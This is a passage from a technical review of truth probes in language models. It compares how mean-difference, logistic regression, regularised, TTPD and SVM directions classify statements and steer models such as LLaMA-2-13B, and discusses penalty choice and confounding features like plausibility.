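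The mean difference's NIEs in LLaMA-13B are much higher for true statements than for false ones. Two of them are above 1, and the highest is 1.41. An NIE above 1 means the intervention overshot, so the steered model labels true statements as false more confidently than it does statements that really are false. For the strongest intervention, Marks and Tegmark report that the model's average prediction went from a 77% probability of TRUE to a 92% probability of FALSE. If the two labels share all of the probability, the probability difference fell from 0.54 to −0.84. An NIE of 1.41 then implies that the average false statement had a difference of about −0.44 before any intervention, or a 72% probability of FALSE, compared with 92% for the steered true statements.

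An overshoot of this size is possible only because the model was not fully confident before the intervention. If it had given every true statement a difference of 1 and every false one a difference of −1, no intervention could have scored above 1. The same intervention can therefore produce a higher NIE in a less confident model. Unequal confidence also helps explain why the two kinds of change can give such different values, since a model that starts nearer to one extreme has more room to move towards the other.

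The mean difference's 1.41 is stronger evidence than CCS's 0.96 that the model responds to a direction. But if the aim is to reproduce what happens when a statement is actually false, the target is 1, and 1.41 overshoots it by almost as much as logistic regression's 0.58 falls short. CCS comes closest by far. The mean difference still has the advantage in most of the other comparisons, including all of those in LLaMA-2-13B, where none of its values exceeds 1.

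The two versions also report different results for LLaMA-2-13B. For probes trained on `cities`, the logistic regression effect on false statements fell from 0.21 in the December version to 0.13 in the final one, while the mean-difference effect stayed at 0.77. The ratio of the mean-difference effect to the logistic regression effect therefore rose from 3.7 to 5.9. Because the denominator is so small, a small absolute change in it changes the ratio a lot, so the difference between two NIEs is a steadier summary of the gap than their ratio.

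A different fit of the logistic regression probe can't fully explain the change. The mean difference has no optimiser or penalty to adjust, yet its effect on true statements also rose, from 0.81 to 0.90, so something else in the experiment must have changed.

### The Murano reproduction

The only published rerun covers a small part of these interventions. *MURANO* computed the mean difference from `cities` and `neg_cities` at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and added it at the same two tokens in layers 8 to 14. The NIE was 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the final version of the original paper.

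This is good evidence that the mean difference's large effect doesn't come from a bug in the original code. It provides little evidence about the gap, because the developers did not steer with logistic regression or CCS. They also did not rerun the interventions in the 70B model, or with directions from `cities` alone or from the numerical comparisons. The low values for logistic regression, which make the finding surprising, still come only from Marks and Tegmark's runs.

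The replication compared the accuracy of logistic regression and mean-difference probes, using two combinations of training data and six test datasets. The largest of the 24 differences from the original figures was 10.53 percentage points, a much looser match than for the intervention results. This matters because the original finding is that the probes differ in causal effect despite having similar accuracies. A researcher who reruns the full experiment should therefore measure accuracy and causal effect with the same fitted probes.

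### How the logistic regression probe was trained

The value of 0.13 comes from one particular fit, and it is unclear how much it would change with another. In the paper, Marks and Tegmark do not give the optimiser, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the length of training. They do not list these settings on the front page of their code repository, *geometry of truth*, either. There, they direct readers to `probes.py` for the probe definitions and `interventions.py` for the steering experiments.

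These settings affect the direction because `cities` has only 1,496 statements and LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so many weight vectors separate the classes perfectly. The one the optimiser returns depends on its starting point, its update steps and when it stops.

The starting point is the least obvious of these. The gradient of the logistic loss is a weighted sum of the training activations, so plain gradient descent can change the weights only within the space those activations span. For `cities`, this space has at most 1,496 dimensions. If training starts from random weights, their components in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,624, never change unless weight decay shrinks them. These components don't affect predictions on the training data, because the training activations have no component in those dimensions.

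Random components left over from the probe's initialization can affect steering. The mean difference lies within the span of the training activations, so any leftover random component lowers its cosine with the probe. The scaling rule then shortens the steering vector, and part of what remains points in a random direction. Logistic regression would then look less effective for a reason unrelated to interference between features. Initializing the probe at zero would avoid this problem.

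The choice of optimiser also affects the probe's direction. Plain gradient descent from zero starts out along the mean difference, but Adam, a common alternative, does not, because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient by its recent size. Its first step moves every coordinate by about the same amount, keeping only the signs. If the coordinates of the mean difference are spread roughly like a Gaussian, the direction of this step has a cosine of about 0.80 with the mean difference (an angle of 37°), before the probe has learned anything about interference.

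Weight decay could matter most, and a result from outside truth probing gives some idea of how much. When Emneby and colleagues added a penalty to their least-squares probe for birth years, the error after a swap fell from 13.7 to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of the direction they had trained on swaps. Their probe was not a logistic regression and they chose the penalty for its causal effect, so a truth probe might not improve as much. Still, this result means that one fit with unreported settings is weak evidence about what logistic regression can do in general. Fitting the `cities` probe from several starting points and with a range of penalties, then steering with each one, would show whether 0.13 is typical.

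## Regularisation and the directions between classifier and mean difference

The direction that logistic regression returns depends on the strength of its L2 penalty and on when training stops. If the classes are separable, it tends towards the maximum-margin separator with a weak penalty and long training, while a strong penalty makes it the mean difference δ. Marks and Tegmark therefore measured the effect of 0.13 for only one of the directions that logistic regression can return.

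### The limit of a strong penalty

Suppose a probe's weights w are zero and its bias has the best constant value. The probe then gives every statement the probability π, the share of true statements. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is

average of (π − yᵢ)xᵢ = π(πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻) − πμ⁺ = −π(1 − π)δ.

An L2 penalty adds λw to this gradient. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and the gradient of the loss stays close to this value. The two terms then balance at

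w ≈ π(1 − π)δ/λ.

The weights are tiny, but they point along δ. Some software sums the loss over the n statements instead of averaging it. The gradient is then −nπ(1 − π)δ, so the penalty has to be n times as large for the same result. The default setting in the Python library scikit-learn corresponds to λ = 1/n in the averaged form, which is about 0.0007 for the 1,496 statements in `cities`.

The first step of gradient descent points along δ for the same reason, if the bias starts at its best constant value. Stopping early therefore acts much like a penalty. For least squares, t steps of size η have roughly the effect of a penalty of 1/(ηt). For logistic regression on separable data, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the path of gradient descent with the path traced by gradually weakening the penalty. Both paths can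 start along δ and both end at the maximum-margin separator, but they may differ in between.

With a slightly weaker penalty, the spread of the activations starts to matter. Expanding the loss to second order around zero weights gives

w ≈ (Σₓ + kI)⁻¹δ, with k = λ/(π(1 − π)),

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations and k is 4λ for balanced classes. Replacing Σₓ with the within-class covariance Σ changes only the length of the result, so the direction is that of (Σ + kI)⁻¹δ. This expression gives the Fisher discriminant at k = 0 and approaches δ as k grows. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where a feature f interferes with truth, the range looks like this:

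| k | Angle from δ | Accuracy | Effect of a step of length one, if later layers read along δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3° | 94.8% | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 20.8° | 89.5% | 0.93 |
| 22.5 | 4.3° | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0° | 77.9% | 1.00 |

Accuracy falls steadily here because the example uses the exact covariance. When the covariance is estimated from a limited number of statements, some penalty usually improves accuracy on new statements.

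Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before fitting is one of two common choices that change where the range ends. A strong penalty then gives weights proportional to δⱼ/sⱼ, where δⱼ is the class difference in coordinate j and sⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original activations divides by sⱼ again, giving δⱼ/sⱼ². If two coordinates have the same class difference but variances of 1 and 100, this direction is about 44° from δ, however strong the penalty. To get δ from such a probe, one would have to treat its weights as a displacement in the rescaled space and multiply by sⱼ.

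The other choice is what to penalise. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) studies penalties on the probe's scores instead of its weights. For Gaussian data, any convex penalty of this kind leads to the Fisher discriminant, because the loss depends only on the mean and spread of the scores, and the best direction has the smallest spread relative to its mean. If a paper describes a probe only as "regularised", readers therefore can't tell whether the regularisation moved the direction towards δ or away from it.

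### Why least squares favours directions with little variance

Emneby and colleagues explain what the penalty does in detail for least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They describe the activations by their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The squared error then splits into a separate problem for each component, and the best weight on a component is

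weight = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations' values along that component, and λ is the penalty on the summed error. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone.

In a finite sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it. If the component has standard deviation σ and the target has standard deviation 1, this covariance is typically about σ/√n. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A penalty makes the weight go to zero instead.

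For example, with 8,000 samples, a meaningful component with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a least-squares weight of 0.5, while a meaningless component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets about 1.1. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces these weights to 0.22 and about 0.0001. Without a penalty, the meaningless component can dominate the probe's direction, even though swapping values along it hardly affects the output.

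Emneby and colleagues tested this in two models. The first was a small transformer that Shai and colleagues (2024) had trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the network must track how likely each hidden state is, and Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to those three probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. They fitted probes with a range of penalties, selected the probe with the lowest intervention loss, and compared it with ordinary least squares and DAS.

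| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Selected penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Selected penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
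| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

(In the small transformer each method gives a plane, so the angles there are between planes.)

Intervening with the unpenalised probe for birth years gives a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention, and the probe's direction is almost at right angles to the DAS direction. The selected probe closes most of the gap to DAS, even though each candidate was fitted only to predict birth years and intervention data was used only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

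The unpenalised probe's weight was spread over many components in Llama-2-7B, so some combination of them might have affected the model's behaviour. Emneby and colleagues therefore used DAS to search within the 100 most heavily weighted components, but found no direction with an appreciable effect.

Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the selected probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. It would not have done so in the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe still had about a tenth of the selected probe's error on held-out sequences, although intervening along it had almost no effect. Sampling noise can't explain the small transformer's main results, because Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes for those results to every possible sequence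 of up to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Dividing by a tiny variance inflates any covariance, whether it comes from chance or from information that the network encodes but doesn't use.

In both models, the intervention loss fell as the penalty increased and then rose again. As λ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for two-class labels gives the direction of δ. For birth years, the counterpart of the mean difference therefore has a less accurate effect than a moderately penalised probe. The penalty doesn't simply select the direction with the most variance. In Llama-2-7B, the largest principal component had about 6,700 times the variance of the selected direction, which had little weight on that component.

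Emneby and colleagues restrict their theory to regression on continuous targets, though they point out that most probing is logistic. They tested one language model and did not study truth. They show that unpenalised probes tend to fail, but they do not show that penalised probes must succeed.

A result for Gaussian data gives some reason to expect the same mechanism in logistic probes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) quotes it from Mai and colleagues (2019), who studied penalised logistic regression on Gaussian classes when the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large. On average, the weights are proportional to (λI + cΣ)⁻¹δ, where c is a positive constant that depends on the problem. The weights also vary randomly around this average, and their spread along a principal component with standard deviation σ is proportional to σ/(λ + cσ²). As σ shrinks, this spread grows as 1/(cσ)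 if there is no penalty, as in least squares, but goes to zero if there is one. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the result supports extending the theory to logistic probes but doesn't replace a test on truth probes.

### Probing and steering along the range

In the closest test for truth directions, Sadeghi and Becker computed the direction of (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ for 13 values of λ and measured how well each of these directions, and δ itself, classifies and steers. Ridge regression on truth labels gives exactly the same family of directions, with λ/n in place of λ, so their experiment also applies Emneby and colleagues' idea to two-class labels.

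They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they fitted the directions to 2,944 true and false answers from TruthfulQA and tested them on the remaining questions. They measured steering by the change in the model's log-likelihood for the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and compared all directions at the same small side effect on unrelated text. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because activations in Gemma are far larger than those in Llama.

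| Model | Best AUROC | Steering at λ = τ | At 10τ | At 100τ | Effect of δ, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

(The three steering columns are relative to the effect of δ. A nat is the unit of log-likelihood, and a change of 0.33 nats multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.4.)

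Classification was best near λ = τ in every model. The effect of steering was almost zero for λ below about 0.1τ, grew as λ increased, and levelled off well above τ. AUROC fell as λ rose past τ. It fell furthest in Gemma, where δ scored 0.596 on truthfulness, which is close to chance. Adding δ still moved Gemma's answers by 0.56 nats.

The AUROC and the steering effect change at different rates as λ increases. In Llama, increasing λ from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC by only 0.0065 but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of δ's. Two researchers could therefore fit probes with nearly the same accuracy and report very different gaps in causal effect. This is the most direct evidence that the size of the gap depends on the fit, although these directions were computed from a formula, not by training a logistic regression.

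Sadeghi and Becker identified the set of directions that the data could not distinguish from the best one, separately for classification and for steering. They compared the two sets at ten layers of each model, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The best directions for steering were closer to δ than the best directions for classification in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where δ had no useful effect. The pattern is consistent, but layers of the same model share their texts and much of their content, so the results amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

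The results don't establish that δ is the best direction for steering. For truthfulness at the main layers, the largest advantage of an intermediate direction was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. Outside the main layers, intermediate directions did clearly better at layers 16 and 18 in Llama, layer 15 in Gemma, and six of the ten layers tested in Qwen (10, 12, 18, 20, 24 and 28). δ has a small effect at many of these layers, so the advantage looks large as a percentage of it. At layer 20 of Qwen, for instance, the intermediate direction moved the answers by 0.30 nats and δ by 0.13, whereas at layer 14 δ moved them by 0.59.

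For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the held-out reviews steered 27–56% more strongly than δ on the other half, in all three models. However, Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the directions to the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When they fitted the directions to the steering prompts themselves, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect of the direction at λ = τ also fell from 76–100% of the effect of δ to 22–54%. A mean difference from one kind of text may therefore steer poorly on another, and part of the apparent advantage of regularised probes can come from this mismatch.

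Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the effect of δ from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and an intermediate direction then did 87% better than δ. With matched texts, the best direction for steering was still closer to δ than the best direction for classification in all six combinations of model and concept, but its exact position changed.

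The gap between δ and the probe was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards treating a question as one they cannot answer, and measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that turned into "I don't know". In Llama, this share rose by 44 percentage points with δ and 32 with the probe, but in Qwen and Gemma the two directions did about equally well. The probes for this concept were chosen by accuracy on held-out questions and used penalties between 3τ and 32τ in at least part of the data, which puts them closer to δ than the truthfulness probes were.

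The multiples of τ don't apply to other experiments. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama-2-7B data, the largest principal component alone contributes about 6.2 to τ, the average variance per dimension. Their selected penalty, λ/n = 1.25, is therefore at most 0.2τ, far below the values that steered best for truthfulness. A few very large components unrelated to the concept can raise τ, so a rule like "use 100τ" would be unreliable.

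### Past the mean difference

A penalty can move a probe as far as δ but no further. Fel and colleagues studied a longer range using continuum regression, a method that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. It looks for the unit vector u that maximises

R²(u) × V(u)^γ.

Here R² is the squared correlation between the label and the activations' values along u, V is the variance of those values, and γ sets the weight given to variance. With γ = 0, only R² matters, and the best direction is the Fisher discriminant. For balanced classes R²(u) equals (u·δ)²/(4V(u)), so with γ = 1 the variance cancels and the best direction is δ. As γ increases beyond 1, the best direction turns towards the first principal component, which does not depend on the labels.

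Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for γ between 0 and 1, the solution is proportional to

(Σₓ + kI)⁻¹δ, with k = γV(u)/(1 − γ).

This is the same range of directions that a penalty gives, so only values of γ above 1 lead anywhere new.

Fel and colleagues tested the range of directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose training images always show waterbirds on water and land birds on land. They trained a classifier on the activations of an image model and penalised it for relying on a chosen background direction. If the direction represents the background, the classifier should learn to rely on the bird instead. They scored each direction by the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate.

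With the Fisher discriminant as the background direction, a linear classifier scored about 61% and a nonlinear one about 63%, lower than with a logistic regression probe. The scores rose quickly with γ, stayed level between about 1 and 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards the first principal component. At γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier scored about 1.5 points higher than with δ, while the linear one did no better.

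Fel and colleagues attribute the poor result at γ = 0 to the low variance along the Fisher discriminant. Penalising a direction along which activations barely vary leaves the classifier free to use the background along other directions. Like the steering results, this result favours directions close to δ, but it comes from a different kind of test. The penalty acts during training, the concept is visual, and a direction that works well for the penalty may not be the best one to add to a language model's activations. The plateau still suggests trying directions slightly past δ, which neither Emneby and colleagues nor Sadeghi and Becker did.

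### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually choose a penalty by accuracy on held-out examples. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for probes intended for steering. For each layer, they rescale the activations, fit logistic regression with several values of λ, and keep the value with the highest validation accuracy. They then refit the probe, convert its weights back to the original activations and scale them to length one.

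Across six models and six datasets, tuning λ in this way raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed λ of 1/n, and by 4.0 points over the mean difference. The gains come from harder concepts; on `cities`, the mean difference already scored between 97.9% and 99.7% at the best layer, and the tuned probe scored between 98.8% and 99.9%. Validation accuracy is little help in choosing λ on statements this easy, which are the ones truth probing relies on most.

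The penalty also makes the direction more reproducible. Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the training data, refitted each probe, and repeated this 20 times. The median cosine between refitted directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with the fixed penalty. The mean difference was more stable than either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) likewise found that stronger penalties reduced the variability of logistic regression directions. Stability is useful for steering because when a direction changes between fits, its effect changes too, but the model doesn't necessarily use a direction that is stable.

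A probe's direction can change with the penalty even when its accuracy barely does. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty on a hallucination probe by a factor of 10,000 and found that its AUROC changed by at most 0.8%. The paper concludes that the direction is robust and that the penalty needs no fine tuning. That may be true for detection, but in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama experiment an equally small loss of AUROC came with more than a threefold increase in the steering effect. *Detection Without Correction* also reports that steering along its probe corrected nothing. Repeating the steering with stronger penalties would be an easy check before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

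*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, because it optimises the separation between them instead of relying on their means. This is a good reason to use it to decide which tokens need steering, but a weaker reason to steer along its weights, since the truthfulness results above favour directions closer to the mean difference.

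Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. The two approaches need different data:

| | Selection by accuracy | Selection by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Labelled statements held out from training | Prompts on which the model's answer can be scored |
| Correct output | Not needed | Needed for intervention loss, but not for a steering effect |
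| Model runs | One per statement, to record activations | One per prompt for every penalty and steering strength |
| Final test | Statements used for neither fitting nor selection | Prompts used for neither fitting nor selection |

Selection by intervention takes more compute, but much less than DAS, since it doesn't require gradients through the model. Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions at six strengths, which is 84 settings for each model and concept. The direction still depends on the labels, because the intervention data are only used to choose among probes already fitted. However, once a researcher has chosen a penalty by the causal effect of the resulting direction, a large effect on the same prompts is no longer independent evidence. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by selecting on one half of the held-out data and testing on the other. Emneby and colleagues reported results on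 the same data they used for selection, but the bias is probably small because they had only about a dozen candidates.

The rule for setting the steering strength can also distort the comparison between penalties. Gao and colleagues push each activation just far enough for the probe to reach a target probability. A strong penalty shrinks the weights and keeps the probe's probabilities near the average, so reaching a target such as 0.9 takes a much longer push. A stronger penalty would appear to steer better partly because the activations were pushed further. Scaling the vectors so that their side effects are equal avoids this.

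When intervention data aren't available, the mean difference is a reasonable default for steering truthfulness, since no intermediate direction clearly beat it at the main layers in Sadeghi and Becker's standard test. Someone who needs one direction for both classification and steering could use the strongest penalty that keeps accuracy close to the best. In their Llama experiment, accepting a 0.01 loss in AUROC would have allowed a move from τ to 10τ. This rule is based on a single curve, and it would fail in a model like Gemma if the accepted loss let the direction get too close to δ, where classification is little better than guessing.

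## Where the mean difference fails or loses its lead

The mean difference δ includes every feature whose average differs between the true and false statements, even if that feature is unrelated to truth. If the true statements in a dataset mention larger cities or contain more probable words, δ points partly along those features. Steering along δ can then change a model's answers through those features rather than through truth.

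### Confounding

In the earlier two-coordinate example, a feature f varied independently of truth. Suppose f is the size of the city, and the true statements now mention larger cities, so f averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. Its spread within each class stays the same, so Σ doesn't change. The class means are now (1.3, 0.4) and (−1.3, −0.4), and

δ = 2θ_t + θ_f = (2.6, 0.8).

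The mean difference δ is 17° from the truth direction. Adding δ makes a statement look truer, but it also makes the city in the statement look larger. Collecting more statements of the same kind wouldn't reduce this angle, because δ is already the exact difference between the means of the two groups.

The Fisher discriminant is now proportional to (5.77, −3.64), which is 32° from truth on the other side. It labels 95% of statements correctly, compared with 79% for δ, but it is still the worse guide to the truth direction. A stronger confound reverses that order:

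| Difference in average f | Angle of δ from truth | Angle of Fisher discriminant from truth | Truth gap left after ablating δ | Truth gap left after ablating Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 34° | 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 17° | 32° | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 36° | 26° | 1.18 | 0.88 |

The angles are equal when the averages differ by about 2.4, or 1.2 standard deviations of f. When they differ by more, the classifier's direction is closer to the truth direction, because Σ⁻¹ shrinks the contribution of any feature that varies widely within each class.

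The last two columns show how far apart true and false statements remain after ablation, measured on new data where f no longer differs between the classes. The distance before ablation is 2. With the strongest confound, ablating δ leaves more than half of that distance. After that ablation, no linear probe could beat a constant guess on the original statements, yet the model could still use truth on new ones. Which direction removes more of the truth signal depends on how badly δ is confounded, so the better direction to ablate can differ between models and concepts.

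The classifier can also point further from truth than the mean difference does. Suppose truth has a class difference of 2 and a variance of 1 within each class, while a confound at right angles to it has a class difference of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. Then δ is (2, 0.5), 14° from truth, and the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (2, 5), 68° from truth. The discriminant gives the confound more weight because the confound varies so little within each class. This makes it about 4 percentage points more accurate than δ.

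A researcher can't tell from labelled activations alone which case applies, because truth and the confound both predict the labels. There is also no safe automatic correction. In the first example, removing δ's component along θ_f, the direction with the most variance within each class, would replace an error of 17° with one of 37° on the other side.

### The effect of a direction fitted to likely text

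The strongest reason to suspect confounding in the LLaMA-2 data is a control in which Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to likely and unlikely nonfactual text. These directions classify truth badly, but in LLaMA-2-13B the mean difference direction has a normalized indirect effect (NIE) of 0.70 on false Spanish statements and 0.54 on true ones. The logistic regression direction from the same text has NIEs of only 0.05 and 0.08.

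In that model, the mean difference from likely text changes the answers more than any logistic regression direction fitted to true and false statements. It also changes them more than the mean difference fitted to `larger_than` and `smaller_than` together, which scores 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark describe likely text as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than truth probes, but these comparisons are an exception.

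Damage to the model can't fully explain the result, because the two effects add up to 1.24, and damage alone would give 1. In LLaMA-2-70B the effects are 0.68 and 0.27. Their sum is slightly below 1, so damage alone could still explain the result there.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the test set may be the cause. Truth and log probability correlate at 0.95 among the `sp_en_trans` statements, so a model could label nearly all of them correctly by judging how plausible they are. Steering along a plausibility direction would then change its labels. This explanation is reasonable, but the correlation uses probabilities from LLaMA-2-70B and doesn't show that the 13B model judges these statements by plausibility. Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they could not answer.

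At least two other explanations are possible. The model's directions for likelihood and truth may overlap, so that pushing along one also pushes along the other. The vector may also be unusually long, because the scaling rule leaves a mean difference at its full length and activations for likely and very unlikely tokens could lie far apart.

Steering on `neg_sp_en_trans`, where the implausible statements are mostly the true ones, would help separate these explanations. If the model has learned from the labelled examples in the prompt to treat implausible statements as true, adding the likelihood vector should make it answer "FALSE" more often. If the vector instead acts through the model's representation of truth, adding it should still make the model answer "TRUE" more often.

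Until someone runs that test, the likely-text direction is the natural baseline for the mean difference from `cities`. The margin over that baseline is small on false statements (0.77 against 0.70) and much larger on true statements (0.90 against 0.54). The result on true statements is therefore better evidence that the `cities` direction contains something beyond plausibility.

### Cancelling confounds with opposite statements

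A researcher can cancel some confounds by choosing the training statements. Suppose a second dataset reverses the relation between f and truth, so that f averages −0.5 for true statements and 0.5 for false ones. Its mean difference is (1.4, −0.8). Pooling equal numbers of statements from both datasets averages the two mean differences:

½(2.6, 0.8) + ½(1.4, −0.8) = (2, 0).

The pooled δ lies exactly along the truth direction. The Fisher discriminant's angle barely changes, from 32° to about 34°, because f still varies within each class and the classifier still tilts away from it.

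Marks and Tegmark apply this idea by adding negations to `cities`, which reverses the link between truth and close association. A feature cancels exactly only if its effects in the two datasets are equal and opposite. Plausibility, for example, correlates more strongly with truth in `cities` than in `neg_cities`, so some of it may remain. Features that correlate positively with truth in both datasets, such as being widely believed, don't cancel at all.

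The following figures are averages of the effects on true and false Spanish statements:

| Model | Method | `cities` | With negations | `larger_than` | With `smaller_than` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

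Adding negations to `cities` helps both methods in both models. The gain is largest for logistic regression in the 13B model, although part of it may come from having twice as many training statements.

Adding `smaller_than` has the opposite result in the 13B model, where the effect of the mean difference falls from 0.71 to 0.26 on false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 on true ones. This surprised Marks and Tegmark, because the probes trained on both datasets were more accurate on the Spanish statements than those trained on `larger_than` alone.

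The length of the vector could explain both findings. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations, `larger_than` and `smaller_than` separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in the same direction in the 70B model. Two nearly opposite mean differences mostly cancel, leaving a short vector. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the averages of f differ by 4 in one dataset and by −4 in the other. Pooling the datasets turns δ from 36° off truth to exactly along it, but shortens δ from 5.4 to 2. Classification depends only on the direction of δ, so accuracy can improve. The steering effect also depends on the length of δ, and falls from 4.4 to 2 if the later layers read along truth.

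This explanation also fits the logistic regression result, because the scaling rule makes each probe's vector a projection of δ, so a shorter δ shortens them all. It fits the 70B model too, where the datasets separate the same way and the effect hardly changes. The explanation is untested, because the published results don't include the vectors' lengths. Steering with the old and new vectors at equal length would test it.

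TTPD, the method of Bürger and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a label for negation. It estimates the general truth direction t_G separately from t_P, the direction that flips with negation. If a share a of the statements in each class is affirmative, the mean difference is

δ = 2t_G + 2(2a − 1)t_P.

With affirmative statements only, δ contains as much of t_P as of t_G. With three affirmative statements for each negated one, it contains half as much of t_P as of t_G. Only an even split removes t_P from δ. TTPD's regression recovers t_G without an even split, as long as both kinds of statement are present, so it is most useful when the data are unbalanced.

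TTPD corrects only for features that someone has labelled. A researcher could add log probability to the regression in the same way, but this would work poorly on a dataset like `sp_en_trans`, where log probability and truth are almost the same variable.

### Truth directions in other models

The mean difference came last in the largest comparison on truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, for 48 combinations of model and dataset. They cut each statement off before its answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and added or subtracted a direction at the last remaining token. They measured how much more this changed the log probability of the correct answer than the log probability of random tokens of the same length.

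Their score is the absolute value of this difference divided by the residual standard deviation. They call it the normalized interaction effect, which is a different measure from the NIE despite having the same initials. They compared the mean difference with TTPD and two versions of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. One SVM used only the last token of each statement, while the other, sAwMIL, used all the tokens and learned which ones indicate truth.

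| Direction | Effect at 1 standard deviation | Effect at 3 standard deviations | Significant combinations at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| SVM | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't test logistic regression, but the SVM is closely related, since both can end up at the maximum-margin separator. Their datasets contain almost equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the original TTPD would return nearly the same direction as the mean difference. Their version of TTPD, as they describe it, should be closer to the Fisher discriminant. The gap between 0.411 and 0.155 is therefore probably due to using a classifier's direction instead of δ, and is weak evidence that separating out polarity helps.

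Several features of the test make the ranking hard to compare with the LLaMA-2 results:

- **The sign.** The score is an absolute value, so a direction that consistently makes the correct answer less likely scores as well as one that makes it more likely.
- **The residual.** A vector with a large average effect scores poorly if the effect varies a lot between statements.
- **The labels.** The SVMs learned to separate true statements from both false ones and ones about invented things. Their directions may partly represent whether the model recognises a name, which could help it recall the right answer.
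- **The site.** The vectors act before the statement is complete. The test therefore measures what the model writes next, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured how it labels a finished statement.

The difference in labels doesn't apply to TTPD, which uses only true and false statements. The size of the push is unlikely to explain the gap either. If all the directions have length one, a push of three standard deviations is longer along δ whenever activations vary more along δ than along the other directions, which should favour the mean difference. Signed effects would show whether the classifiers' lead is real. If it is, δ may be the wrong default for steering what a model writes mid-sentence, even if it works well for changing labels.

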